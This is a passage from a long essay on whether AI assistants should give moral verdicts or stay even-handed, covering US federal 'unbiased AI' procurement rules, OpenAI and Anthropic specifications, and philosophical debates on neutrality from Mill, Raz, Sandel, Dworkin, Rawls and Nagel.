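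The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance to agencies in December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The office restated the neutrality principle but left out "such as DEI." It told agencies to collect basic documents from every vendor and allowed them to ask for more, such as the results of tests that pair prompts on political topics. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its own instructions to contracting staff in May.

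Agencies now differ in how closely they follow the order's wording. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, named DEI as a prohibited dogma in a draft contract clause in March 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the version issued this fall drops the ban on encoding ideological judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" toward factual and objective answers. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The Pentagon has stayed closer to the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo in which the department told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them contract language for enforcing both principles.

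### Accuracy and human rights

Defenders of the assistants say that some answers conservatives call left-leaning are simply accurate. The evidence attributes recent warming to human activity, and it would be absurd to soften that answer because Republicans doubt it more often than Democrats do. Conservatives who invoke the order's truth-seeking principle have to accept accurate answers like this one.

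But this doesn't explain everything. MIT News reported that researchers trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, on objective truths and falsehoods, and the reward models still leaned left. The lean was strong on climate and on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, but weak or even reversed on taxes and the death penalty. That would be an odd pattern if the models leaned left because the truth does.

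Conservatives also question whether assistants are accurate enough to use the defense. Issues & Insights (2026), a conservative opinion site, counted 74 false answers to 400 questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, and found that only 46 percent of the sources they supplied were real and valid. This is a good reason not to trust a chatbot's citations, but errors can favor either side. Grok did worst on sources, at 32 percent, so the figures are weak evidence that progressive politics is the cause.

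One defense of treating certain moral answers as settled is that they rest on human rights norms most of the world has endorsed. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI called human safety and human rights "paramount" to its mission, and conservatives don't object when an assistant condemns torture or human trafficking. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 forbids slavery and torture. But it doesn't mention abortion or gender identity, and it calls the family "the natural and fundamental group unit of society" and gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education, so a conservative could quote it as readily as a progressive. A company may have good arguments for extending human rights to questions the declaration doesn't address, but it can't cite the 1948 agreement to settle them.

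### Whether the order takes sides too

All the ideas Trump named as ideological are associated with the left. The order does not mention Christian nationalism, for instance, or the belief that women should obey their husbands. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning." Some of the listed concepts also have factual content. Psychologists, for example, have studied unconscious bias for decades and still dispute how well their tests predict behavior. A model that followed the truth-seeking principle would explain that research and the dispute about it, but a nervous vendor might want it to avoid the subject.

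Supporters of the order can reply that the neutrality principle mentions DEI only as an example and would equally forbid a model from favoring right-wing dogma. Trump named the ideology he believed had caused the recorded failures. They can add that the order covers only what the government buys, and that any customer may decide what to buy. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace.

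The point about purchasing answers a charge of censorship but not one of bias, because a customer can have a moral agenda too. Officials have also acted outside purchasing. MRC Free Speech America reports that Missouri's attorney general sent letters to the heads of Google, OpenAI and Meta after the group's parent organization accused their chatbots of bias against Trump. The reply that DEI is only an example is stronger, especially since the budget office deleted the phrase. Whether the principle is neutral in practice then depends on how agencies test for violations. Baker Botts warned that the March draft offered no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, and that the government might therefore treat a company's tests for racial bias, which state laws increasingly require, as ideological. Vendors would also need to know whether an unprompted defense of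 traditional marriage violates the principle as surely as an unprompted lecture on systemic racism.

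## The case for an even-handed default

Defenders of the current default tell both groups of critics that an assistant should not share its verdict on an open question, whatever that verdict is. They worry about an assistant's influence even when its verdict is correct.

### The companies' reasons

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI called forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity" and told the assistant not to steer users toward its own conclusions. It counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering, so an assistant could break the rule without saying anything false. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to private life. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when things started to change.

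OpenAI wrote in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) that too much opinion from ChatGPT "can feel like overreach." Anthropic likewise argues that a model fails to respect users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side. Anthropic has trained Claude on written character traits since early 2024, and one of them, written in Claude's voice, is that it isn't "my place to offer an opinion" on subjects such as abortion and gun control. Anthropic also warns in Claude's constitution that AI can damage people's thinking by making them complacent and dependent.

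OpenAI has a further reason related to its own power. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The passage is about obedience, but the same concern applies to moral questions. If an unelected company taught its assistant a verdict on euthanasia, it would be giving that verdict to everyone who asked.

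This is the best reading of OpenAI's remark that the goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it." OpenAI admitted that the assistant might stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong, which is a drawback because some of those people will be right.

OpenAI kept the even-handed default when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Without that restriction, an assistant could tell all users that their existing opinions were correct and treat this as respecting their preferences.

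### One adviser for hundreds of millions of people

A columnist who opposes euthanasia competes with columnists who support it. OpenAI's models, by contrast, serve hundreds of millions of people, and a lean in one model would appear in all its conversations.

Suppose a country is evenly split on some moral question, and a tenth of the people on each side would adopt whatever view their adviser stated. If they consult thousands of advisers who are themselves evenly split, the changes roughly cancel out. If they all consult one assistant that gives a verdict, the changes all go the same way, and the split becomes 55 to 45. That might be an improvement if the verdict is right, but if it is wrong, there are also fewer dissenters to point out the mistake.

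*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models favor common ways of writing and thinking, and that users who rely on them start to do the same. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how this effect could compound. Models learn beliefs from human text and repeat them to users, whose beliefs then enter the training data of later models. The paper supports this with a mathematical model and simulations in which language models stand in for people. These show how diversity could shrink, but not whether it is shrinking among real users, some of whom use assistants to explore unfamiliar ideas.

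The evidence from real users is mixed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's stated priorities toward values centered on themselves. The shift was in the same direction for models from three different families, which supports the worry about a common influence. But the participants did not detectably become more alike in their values or in the advice they gave. These findings are compatible, because a population can shift in one direction while its members remain as different from one another as before.

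Some philosophers doubt that uniformity is bad in itself. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, such as hiring or lending, and warns against relying on the analogy with a farm that plants a single crop. It finds that considerations of personal agency favor a single algorithm in some ways and several in others. Uniformity seems more worrying in moral opinion, because people often discover a moral mistake by arguing with someone who doesn't share it.

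The argument from scale also depends on how readily users defer to assistants. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) cites research in which people judged moral advice from language models trustworthy, perhaps more so than advice from ethicists. If that is typical, assistants' moral verdicts would strongly influence users.

An assistant that withholds its opinion reduces this influence but does not remove it. If it always presented euthanasia as a conflict between personal choice and the sanctity of life, it would teach hundreds of millions of people that these were the only two considerations. Some of them might never think about the pressure that legal euthanasia puts on disabled people.

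### Trust across political lines

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy, and OpenAI describes defaults such as objectivity as "anchors for trust and predictability." The practical argument is that people who think an assistant has taken sides against them will discount what it says about other things. For example, if an assistant tells a man that his view of abortion is wrong, he may not believe what it says about a vaccine.

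That is plausible, but Anthropic offers no evidence for it in its post on political bias. Research on moral advice suggests that many people trust assistants too easily, and if so, they would benefit from trusting them a little less. The companies also have a commercial motive. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and a business that sells to everyone has an obvious reason not to offend half its customers.

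The argument is stronger for groups. If conservatives come to see the leading assistants as opponents, they can move to one whose answers they agree with, and Musk has already marketed Grok as the alternative to "woke" AI. Moral opinion would then stay diverse, but the two camps would no longer share a source for the facts.

### Mistaken majorities and Mill's argument

In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, Virginia's law for sterilizing people it classed as feebleminded. Many scientists, progressives and Protestant clergy then supported eugenics, and Catholics were among its main critics. An assistant trained on the respectable opinion of the day and told to give verdicts might well have defended the law. One told to withhold verdicts would at least have passed on the critics' objections, though it would not have called the law wrong.

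John Stuart Mill gave the classic general argument in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), where he made a four-step case against silencing opinions. Some of the steps work better than others when an assistant presents an opposing view it doesn't hold.

Mill began with the possibility that the silenced opinion is true. People who suppress it because they are sure it is false assume they cannot be mistaken. This reasoning also applies to an assistant, since an argument is equally good whoever states it. But it conflicts with OpenAI's version of the due-weight rule, which weighs a view partly by how widely people accept it. In 1958 Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. An assistant that allotted space in proportion to approval would have given the case for such marriages one sentence in 25.

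Mill then pointed out that an unpopular opinion, even if mostly false, may contain some truth that the prevailing one lacks. An assistant can help by explaining what each side has noticed that the other has missed. With the usual format of a paragraph for and a paragraph against, the user has to work this out alone.

Mill thought that even if the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear anyone contest it will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. An assistant can argue against a user's opinion for as long as the user wants. OpenAI approved a reply that makes the case for taxes to a user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support, which is close to Mill's standard. But a user who simply asks about taxes gets a summary, which does little to test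 their reasons.

Mill's last argument was that without real opposition, people forget what their own doctrine means. They keep repeating it, but it stops affecting how they live. An assistant is least useful here, because Mill said that people must hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them." A Catholic nurse who gives up a job because she won't assist at abortions shows what her belief requires of her, which an assistant can't do by arguing her case and then, a minute later, the opposite. Where an important truth has no living opponents, Mill accepted as a substitute the best arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up." But abortion has plenty of sincere advocates on each side, so the assistant could recommend their writing.

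None of this shows that an assistant should withhold its own verdict. Mill objected to deciding a question for other people "without allowing them to hear what can be said on the contrary side." An assistant that gave the strongest arguments for each view and then its own verdict would meet that objection. Mill also published many verdicts of his own, including one in favor of votes for women. A defender of reticence therefore has to add the argument from scale, and claim that too many users would accept the verdict without considering the arguments.

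### Judges, mediators and civil servants

Askell and colleagues liken Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, because all three serve the public across moral and political divides. A divorce mediator helps a couple agree on who keeps the house without saying whose fault the divorce was. A British civil servant may draft a benefit cut for one government and reverse it for the next. This restraint is part of what makes them useful, since a husband would not go to a mediator who had already sided with his wife.

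The comparison with judges, mediators and civil servants fails in several places. Judges keep quiet about their politics, but they rule on the question before them and publish their reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. A mediator has both parties in the room, so each can protest if she misstates their case, whereas an assistant usually hears about a family quarrel from only one member. Civil servants leave the moral choices to ministers whom voters can remove, but users can't vote out the executives of an AI company.

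People also have little need for moral advice from judges or civil servants. Nobody asks a judge whether to put an aging father in a nursing home, so her reticence does little harm. An assistant's reticence does more harm when someone consults it about everything.

Genetic counselors are a closer match. When a couple learns that a fetus has a serious condition, the counselor explains the prognosis and the options but, by long professional tradition, doesn't recommend continuing or ending the pregnancy. The conversation is private, and the couple will live with the decision. Clients still ask what the counselor would do, and people in the profession have argued for decades about whether declining to answer respects clients or abandons them.

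### Reticence without relativism

An assistant can decline to give a verdict on a moral question without accepting moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person. A schoolteacher can be certain that abortion is wrong and still keep her view from her pupils because she thinks they should work the question out for themselves.

Relativism would undermine the case for reticence. The argument from past mistakes works only if majorities can be wrong about morality. If Americans' approval of forced sterilization in 1927 had made it right for them, it would not have been a mistake.

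Careless wording can still suggest relativism to users. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree." This means only that people will not agree. An assistant that shortened it to "there is no correct answer" would be taking a side in an old philosophical dispute while claiming neutrality. It could avoid this problem by saying "People disagree about this, and here are their reasons."

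### When someone needs an answer

The strongest progressive objection is that some people need an answer and a survey of opinion will hurt them. If a fifteen-year-old asks an assistant whether being gay makes him a bad person, a balanced list of religious and secular perspectives would be cruel.

Defenders of reticence can agree that the assistant should tell him no. Even the Catholic Church, which teaches that gay sex is a sin, doesn't teach that attraction to other boys is one, so the assistant can reassure him without ruling on sexual ethics. But he may go on to ask whether it would be wrong to have a boyfriend, which is harder to answer without such a ruling. If progressives are right that it wouldn't be wrong, a reticent assistant withholds something true that he badly needs to hear.

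The best reply is that a company allowed to give the boy the right answer is also allowed to give him the wrong one. Companies' views and owners can change, as Twitter's did before it dropped its explicit ban on misgendering. A progressive who wants assistants to give moral verdicts should imagine those verdicts coming from a company run by his opponents. This is a good reason for a general rule, but it doesn't help the boy who asked.

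### Choosing where to be reticent

Conservatives can object that a company introduces bias when it chooses which questions its assistant won't take sides on. Suppose an assistant carefully gives both sides on taxes, guns and immigration, but gives its own verdict on every question about gender. Even if its balanced answers were flawless, it would still have taken a side on the subject that matters most to some users. An assistant that gave verdicts on everything would at least make its politics easy to see.

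Requests that don't look like moral questions can involve the same choice. OpenAI approves a reply that helps a user write a business plan for a tobacco company, and treats a reply that starts with the ethics of the business as a violation. Someone who thinks selling cigarettes is seriously wrong would say that OpenAI has settled the question in the seller's favor. OpenAI reasons that the assistant should be non-judgmental and respect intellectual freedom. A conservative might accept that and then ask whether a parent who wants help discouraging a daughter from changing gender would get the same treatment.

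This objection is correct about where to look for bias, but it isn't a reason to prefer verdicts to reticence. If an assistant gave verdicts on everything, the company would have to choose an answer to each question, which would give its staff more chances to impose their own views. The better remedy is to let outsiders influence the sorting. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, and conceded that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A company could also publish a list of the contested questions its assistant answers outright, so that a conservative could count how many of the answers matched his views.

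## The objection that neutrality is itself a moral stance

A company that published such a list would still have to explain why other contested questions get balanced answers, and that explanation would itself include moral judgments. Political philosophers have debated this problem since the 1970s, mostly as it applies to governments. Liberals such as John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), held that a state should not take sides among its citizens' ideas of a good life. Critics replied that every state takes sides, and that a state that claims otherwise is hiding the moral view it acts on.

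Applied to an AI assistant, the objection runs as follows:

1. Someone has to choose how an assistant will respond to a moral question. A balanced summary is a choice, and so is a refusal.
2. Any way of responding helps some moral views more than others.
3. People who disagree about the question will also disagree about what counts as treating the views equally, so nobody can pick out the neutral response without relying on a moral view.
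4. The reasons for wanting neutrality, such as respect for the user's autonomy, are moral reasons too, and some people reject them.

If this objection is right, a company takes a moral position even when its assistant gives both sides. Hardly anyone would deny that a balanced summary is a choice, but people disagree about whether that choice is a moral position.

### Raz on helping and hindering

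Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, made one of the best-known cases against neutral government in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He counts a person as neutral in a conflict only if that person could affect how the parties fare, helps or hinders them equally, and does so because he sees a reason to affect them equally. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) reviews Raz's arguments and the replies to them.

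Raz borrowed an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two quarreling children each ask their father for support. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Raz concluded that neutrality and fairness are different things, and that sometimes there is no reason to be neutral. An assistant that gives equal help to a national campaign group and to its one local opponent is in the father's position. The company can't show that the help was fair just by showing that it was equal. Progressives make a similar argument about reticence, which they say favors dominant views.

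Doing nothing may also not be neutral. When Somalia and Ethiopia went to war, Uruguay had no dealings with either, but it could have sold goods to whichever side was short of them. If withholding the goods hindered that side, Uruguay took sides by staying away. Yet if it had started selling them, most people would have said it had given up its neutrality. Whether Uruguay was neutral depends on the baseline from which we measure help and hindrance. On Iwasa's reading, Raz held that there are always rival baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

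AI assistants face the same difficulty. Suppose a user who has only ever heard her church's arguments asks about abortion. A balanced answer pushes her away from the church's view compared with what she believed before she asked, but not compared with what she would believe after hearing every side.

Wojciech Sadurski, another legal philosopher, replied that the two countries had gone to war with rational expectations about who would supply them, and that these expectations fix the baseline. A published specification could similarly set a baseline for an assistant, since both sides would know in advance what help to expect. Iwasa objects that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions. People can also expect to be treated badly. If a company announced that its assistant would favor one side on abortion, the assistant's answers would surprise nobody but still wouldn't be neutral.

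Raz thought neutrality should cover both people's chances of living by the views they already hold and the likelihood that they will adopt one view instead of another. Sadurski considered the second requirement impossible and unnecessary for a liberal state. Dropping it is harder for an AI assistant than for a state, because a moral answer mostly affects what people come to believe.

Raz argued that a conflict about how to live involves the whole of life, so a neutral state would have to help or hinder each side equally in everything. Sadurski replied that people can usually break such conflicts into narrower ones, such as whether the law should ban obscene books. An assistant answers one question at a time, so it can try to be neutral about abortion without being neutral about everything a Catholic and an atheist disagree on.

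Raz wanted governments to stop trying to be neutral. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism, the view that a state should actively promote good lives.

### Sandel on abortion and slavery

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls proposed that citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality should set those disagreements aside when they settle the basic terms of political life. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, calls this "bracketing." In a review of the book, also titled *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) argued that bracketing a grave moral question is sometimes unreasonable, and that whether it is reasonable depends partly on which of the competing views is true.

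If the Catholic Church is right that human life, in the morally relevant sense, begins at conception, then abortion is morally equivalent to murder, and it is unclear why toleration and women's equality should prevail. A liberal would have to justify setting the question aside despite, by Sandel's figure, some 1.5 million deaths a year. Setting it aside looks far more reasonable to someone who already thinks that a fetus differs morally from a baby. Sandel himself thinks they differ, at least early in pregnancy, and opposes banning abortion, but he objects that liberals rely on this belief while claiming not to.

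Sandel's other example is the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, who were competing for a Senate seat in Illinois. Douglas wanted each territory to decide for itself whether to allow slavery, and claimed not to care whether slavery was "voted up or voted down." He argued that national neutrality was the only hope of holding the country together. Lincoln was not an abolitionist, but he wanted to keep slavery out of the territories. He replied that anyone who sees nothing wrong in slavery can say he does not care how the vote goes, but "no man can logically say it who does see a wrong in it."

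Sandel thinks Rawls would have had trouble explaining in 1858 why Lincoln was right about slavery. Rawls relied on ideas of free and equal citizenship implicit in a country's political culture. Those ideas condemn slavery in the United States today, but in 1858 the Constitution required the return of fugitive slaves, and the Supreme Court had recently ruled that Black Americans were not citizens.

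Thomas Nagel, a philosopher at New York University and a defender of Rawls, thought the comparison with Douglas misrepresented liberalism. In a 2006 review of Sandel's essays in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that a state should be neutral only about questions it doesn't have to decide. Slavery was part of property law and affected how many seats each state had in Congress, so the government could not leave it to private conscience. The government can do that with religious observance, which doesn't require a common decision.

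This answer works better for governments than for assistants. An assistant doesn't have to decide any moral question, so by Nagel's test it could be neutral about slavery too. OpenAI's specification rules that out, but the rule has to be justified on other grounds.

Lincoln's argument doesn't apply directly to assistants either. Douglas's policy would have let slavery spread, whereas an assistant that gives both sides on abortion doesn't permit or prevent abortions. Lincoln was also attacking indifference, and a person can think abortion gravely wrong and still decline to say so. But Sandel's point about bracketing remains a problem. An assistant should say no when asked whether parents may kill a healthy newborn. If abortion is morally the same act, giving both sides on abortion is as bad as giving both sides on killing the newborn.

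A company that treats infanticide as a settled question and abortion as an open one must think that the cases differ. It could say that informed people disagree about abortion but hardly disagree about killing newborns, without claiming that a fetus matters less than a baby. But informed Americans disagreed about slavery in 1858, so the company would have to explain why disagreement should count for so much.

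### Dworkin on standing outside morality

A company might answer this objection by denying that the moral question has an answer. If nothing is right or wrong about abortion, an assistant that gives both sides has not left out the truth. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It* (1996) that this denial is itself a moral claim. He returned to the argument in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), where he imagined four people discussing abortion. One says it is always wrong. Another says it is sometimes a duty, for example for a teenager with no means of raising a child. A third says it is never forbidden and never required, so a woman may do as she likes. The fourth says the others are all mistaken, because abortion is not forbidden, required or permitted.

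Dworkin thought that the fourth speaker was still taking part in the argument, though he seems to be commenting on it from outside. If the fourth speaker is right, nobody has a duty to avoid abortion, which contradicts the person who says it is always wrong. A pregnant woman who asked him whether she must continue the pregnancy would learn that she has no such duty, just as she would from the third speaker. Dworkin also extended Hume's point about "is" and "ought" by arguing that facts alone don't establish the absence of a duty either, so the fourth speaker needs a moral argument.

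Skeptics can answer that denying that duties exist is not a moral claim, just as denying that witches exist is not witchcraft. A company can stay out of this dispute, because its assistant can decline to give moral opinions without denying that duties exist or endorsing relativism. Dworkin distinguished being uncertain whether abortion is wrong from believing that the question has no right answer. People can be uncertain because they find neither side convincing, but they need a positive argument to conclude that there is no right answer.

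### The liberal reply

Rawls and his allies conceded much to their critics and defended something narrower than the word "neutrality" suggests. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* defines the main kinds of neutrality for governments. A state violates neutrality of aim if it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good life more or less successful. It violates neutrality of effect if its policy makes one conception more or less successful, relative to a suitable baseline, without offsetting this for the others. It violates neutrality of justification if its fundamental reason for the policy is a judgment about the value of some conception.

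Rawls gave up neutrality of effect, since even laws that are just make some ways of life harder to sustain. Patten gives the example that basic liberties are bad for boring and unpopular ways of life, because people are free to leave them. According to *Illusions of Difference?* (Young, 2002), Charles Larmore, another defender of political liberalism, also abandoned neutrality of effect as unobtainable. Both philosophers kept neutrality of aim, so Raz's arguments about unequal help could all succeed without refuting what they defended.

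Larmore also denied that a neutral state has to be neutral about morality, and he based neutrality itself on two moral norms. Under the norm of rational dialogue, people who disagree should return to the beliefs they still share, and either settle the matter from there or find a solution that doesn't require settling it. Under the norm of equal respect, they should treat one another as capable of thinking and acting on reasons, so they may not simply impose an outcome by force. Neither norm requires skepticism. Larmore thought people can rightly believe their own views are better supported than others' and still expect reasonable disagreement.

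This defends neutrality as fair terms among people who disagree, but critics reply that the terms are themselves partisan. Nagel (1987), in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, accepts that liberal impartiality is "a substantive moral position." He denies that liberals must also be impartial between liberalism and its rivals, because they would then need a further standard for judging that contest, and another after that. In Patten's simpler example, the United States stays neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. Its reason favors Sweden, but it is still neutral between Denmark and Norway.

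Nagel took seriously the suspicion that liberal impartiality is a "sham." Liberals ask everyone not to use the law to enforce contested moral views, and the results suspiciously often match what liberals already think about sex and religion. As evidence of liberals' good faith, he cited the American Civil Liberties Union's defense of Nazis who wanted to demonstrate in Skokie, Illinois, even though most of its supporters presumably thought the demonstration wrong. An AI company could offer similar evidence by showing that its assistant gives a fair hearing to views that nearly all its staff reject.

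Nagel also admitted that if the law enforces no view of abortion, the effect is the same as if the law rested on the view that abortion is permissible. But the justification for neutrality is different, and he thought it could appeal even to someone who considers abortion wrong. In 2006, replying to a letter from Sandel, he conceded that an appeal to equal respect might not persuade someone who is really convinced that abortion is as bad as killing a child.

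Young also sees Larmore's reliance on the word "reasonable" as a weak point. Larmore seeks terms that reasonable people can accept, but the agreement is much less impressive if we exclude everyone who rejects the terms by calling them unreasonable. Anthropic's constitution has a similar problem because it ties reticence to disagreement among reasonable, informed people.

Nagel's argument also depends on force. He thinks governments must meet an especially strict standard of justification because they make people obey, and he is much more relaxed where nobody is forced. He writes that he can't really complain if someone prays for his soul when he would rather have had a subscription to *Playboy*. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) applies the philosophers' principles to private AI developers as well as states. But an assistant that tells a user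 abortion is wrong doesn't force her to do anything, so the companies can't simply adopt Nagel's case for neutrality. They need reasons that apply without coercion, such as an assistant's influence on hundreds of millions of people.

### An assistant asked about abortion

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether abortion is wrong. Under neutrality of aim, the company may not train the assistant to move her toward either answer, and the assistant may not select facts for that purpose. It may still mention facts that happen to persuade people. For example, more than nine in ten American abortions happen in the first thirteen weeks of pregnancy, and by the end of that period a fetus has fingers and a beating heart. These facts probably help opposite sides, and the assistant can state both. But a company could meet this standard and still have a slanted assistant, because a model can pick up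 a slant from its training text without anyone intending it.

Neutrality of effect would require the assistant to leave the overall balance of opinion unchanged. If a full and accurate answer persuaded three readers in a hundred that abortion is permissible and one in a hundred that it is wrong, the company would have to weaken the more persuasive case or pad the other one until the numbers matched. Every user would then get a worse account of the arguments, which few people on either side would want. The company should still measure the effect, because a large shift in one direction is a reason to check the answer for slant.

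Neutrality of justification concerns the company's reasons for having the assistant answer as it does. A company violates it by presenting both sides of the abortion debate on the grounds that abortion harms nobody. It can remain neutral by giving a reason that people on either side could accept, such as that informed people disagree and the company doesn't want to decide the question for everyone who asks.

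Larmore's version of this standard is hard to meet. As *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* explains, he criticized Mill's defense of liberalism for relying on individuality, a controversial value. OpenAI's appeal to human autonomy is open to the same criticism, because a Catholic who thinks people should form their consciences by the teaching of the Church might not share that ideal.

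Patten argues that a policy can satisfy neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification and still favor one side. A legislature might establish the majority's religion only because it expects this to increase public respect for the state. It would plainly favor that religion over the others without judging whether it is true or valuable. A company could likewise favor whichever side of the abortion debate had more paying customers.

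Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state provides to each side. If a town opens a field to any team that signs up, it treats softball and cricket players alike, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. Even-handedness applies the same idea to assistants. If one user wants a speech for a pro-life rally and another wants one for a pro-choice rally, the assistant should write both equally well, whatever effect the speeches have.

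### Degrees of partiality

The critics are right that an assistant can't be completely neutral about abortion. But even if every answer is partial to some degree, some can be much more partial than others. So it doesn't follow that a balanced answer is as partial as a one-sided one, or that the company might as well have the assistant give a verdict.

Iwasa's own example shows why. He imagines a state that must supply some good at a single level to three citizens, who want it at levels of −4, 1 and 6. No level is equally far from all three, so the state can't be neutral. If it supplies 1, one citizen gets exactly what he wants and the other two are 5 away. If it supplies 6, the distances are 10, 5 and 0. Neither level is neutral, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served citizens is twice as large at 6. Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying 1,000,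 which would leave all three almost equally far from what they want. An assistant that refused to discuss abortion would be neutral in much the same way, since it would help no one who asked about it.

Raz's position on neutrality is less clear than his reputation suggests. Iwasa reads him as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. But the relevant section of *The Morality of Freedom* is titled "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality," and Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" to support a set of technical approximations of neutrality.

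To call one answer less partial than another, we need a standard that both sides can use. Nagel suggests looking for a description of an action that all parties would accept as true and value in roughly the same way. A Catholic ruler who restricts Protestant worship may believe that he is saving souls. The Protestants deny that, but everyone can agree that he is preventing people from practicing their religion, and nobody wants that done to them. Similarly, an opponent of abortion may say that a balanced answer fails to defend children, and a supporter of abortion rights may say that it fails to defend women. But both can check whether the answer states their reasons accurately, and both want it to. This won't settle every choice, such as whether to write "fetus" or "unborn child," but it is enough to rank a careful account of both sides above an answer that caricatures one of them.

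The objection rules out one common defense of balanced answers, that the assistant takes no position at all. Even if OpenAI's assistant truthfully says that it has no opinion on affirmative action, the company has judged that more than one view deserves a hearing, that users are better off without a verdict, and that the question is unlike that of slavery. If the company handles abortion the same way, it makes the same judgments, and someone who believes that abortion kills a child has reason to reject all of them. The company can't claim to have stayed out of the dispute, but it can explain its reticence. It should also admit that if this critic is right about the fetus, its policy may be a serious moral mistake.

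## What makes a moral question open

A company that treats infanticide as settled and abortion as open needs a test that separates settled questions from open ones. Philosophers of education have argued over such tests since the 1970s, because teachers also have to decide whether to lead a class to an answer or let pupils find their own. They call teaching directive when the teacher tries to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and nondirective when she tries only to help them understand the arguments.

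They have proposed three main tests:

- Under the social test, a question is open if many people in fact disagree about it.
- Under the political test, it is open if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and equal citizenship, do not answer it.
- Under the epistemic test, it is open if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason.

### Dearden and Hand on what reason allows

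Robert Dearden, a British philosopher of education, proposed the epistemic test in 1981. Ten years earlier, Charles Bailey had treated controversy as a "social fact" that exists wherever a number of people disagree. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, points out that Bailey's rule would permit a 2014 assignment in which California eighth graders had to examine whether the Holocaust happened. Dearden's rule would not, because denying the Holocaust is contrary to reason. By "reason" he meant the public knowledge and critical standards developed by a given time, so a question can close. For example, people could once reasonably disagree about the far side of the moon but no longer can.

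Michael Hand, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, is the test's best-known defender. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, finds two arguments in his work. The first is that if teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, pupils will conclude that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief," so teachers should endorse a view when the case for it is decisive. The second is that when the case is not decisive, a teacher can bring pupils to a particular belief only by non-rational means, such as emotional pressure, which Hand calls indoctrination.

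Tillson rejects both arguments. Following Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith, two of Hand's critics, he notes that a math teacher who withholds a solution doesn't lead anyone to think there isn't one. He adds that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making the opposite belief unreasonable, so a teacher could honestly persuade a class of something that other reasonable people deny. The math example applies less well to an assistant, because pupils know when they have been given an exercise, while someone who asks whether slavery should be legal and receives two lists of considerations has no reason to think the answer is an exercise.

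Tillson still defends the epistemic test for cases where a mistaken belief would do serious harm. He imagines that only doctors know smoking causes cancer, and that one tells a dying smoker, "you never asked." He argues that anyone who knew had a duty to tell others. On this argument, a company should worry most about false balance when a user may act on the answer.

### Hand on the morality of homosexuality

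In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007), Hand examined whether schools should present the morality of gay sex as an open question. He considered three arguments that gay sex is wrong and concluded that none was rationally defensible. Since only one side had a defensible position, he thought schools should teach pupils that gay sex is morally acceptable.

Hand discussed the work of John Finnis, a Catholic legal philosopher who holds that sex is good only when it unites a married couple in an act of the kind that can produce children. *'Tell them it's OK to be gay'*, a report in the British teachers' magazine Tes, gives some of Hand's replies to such arguments. He said that many sexual acts create emotional closeness, that pleasure is a good reason to do something, and that an objection to sex for pleasure would also rule out chewing gum.

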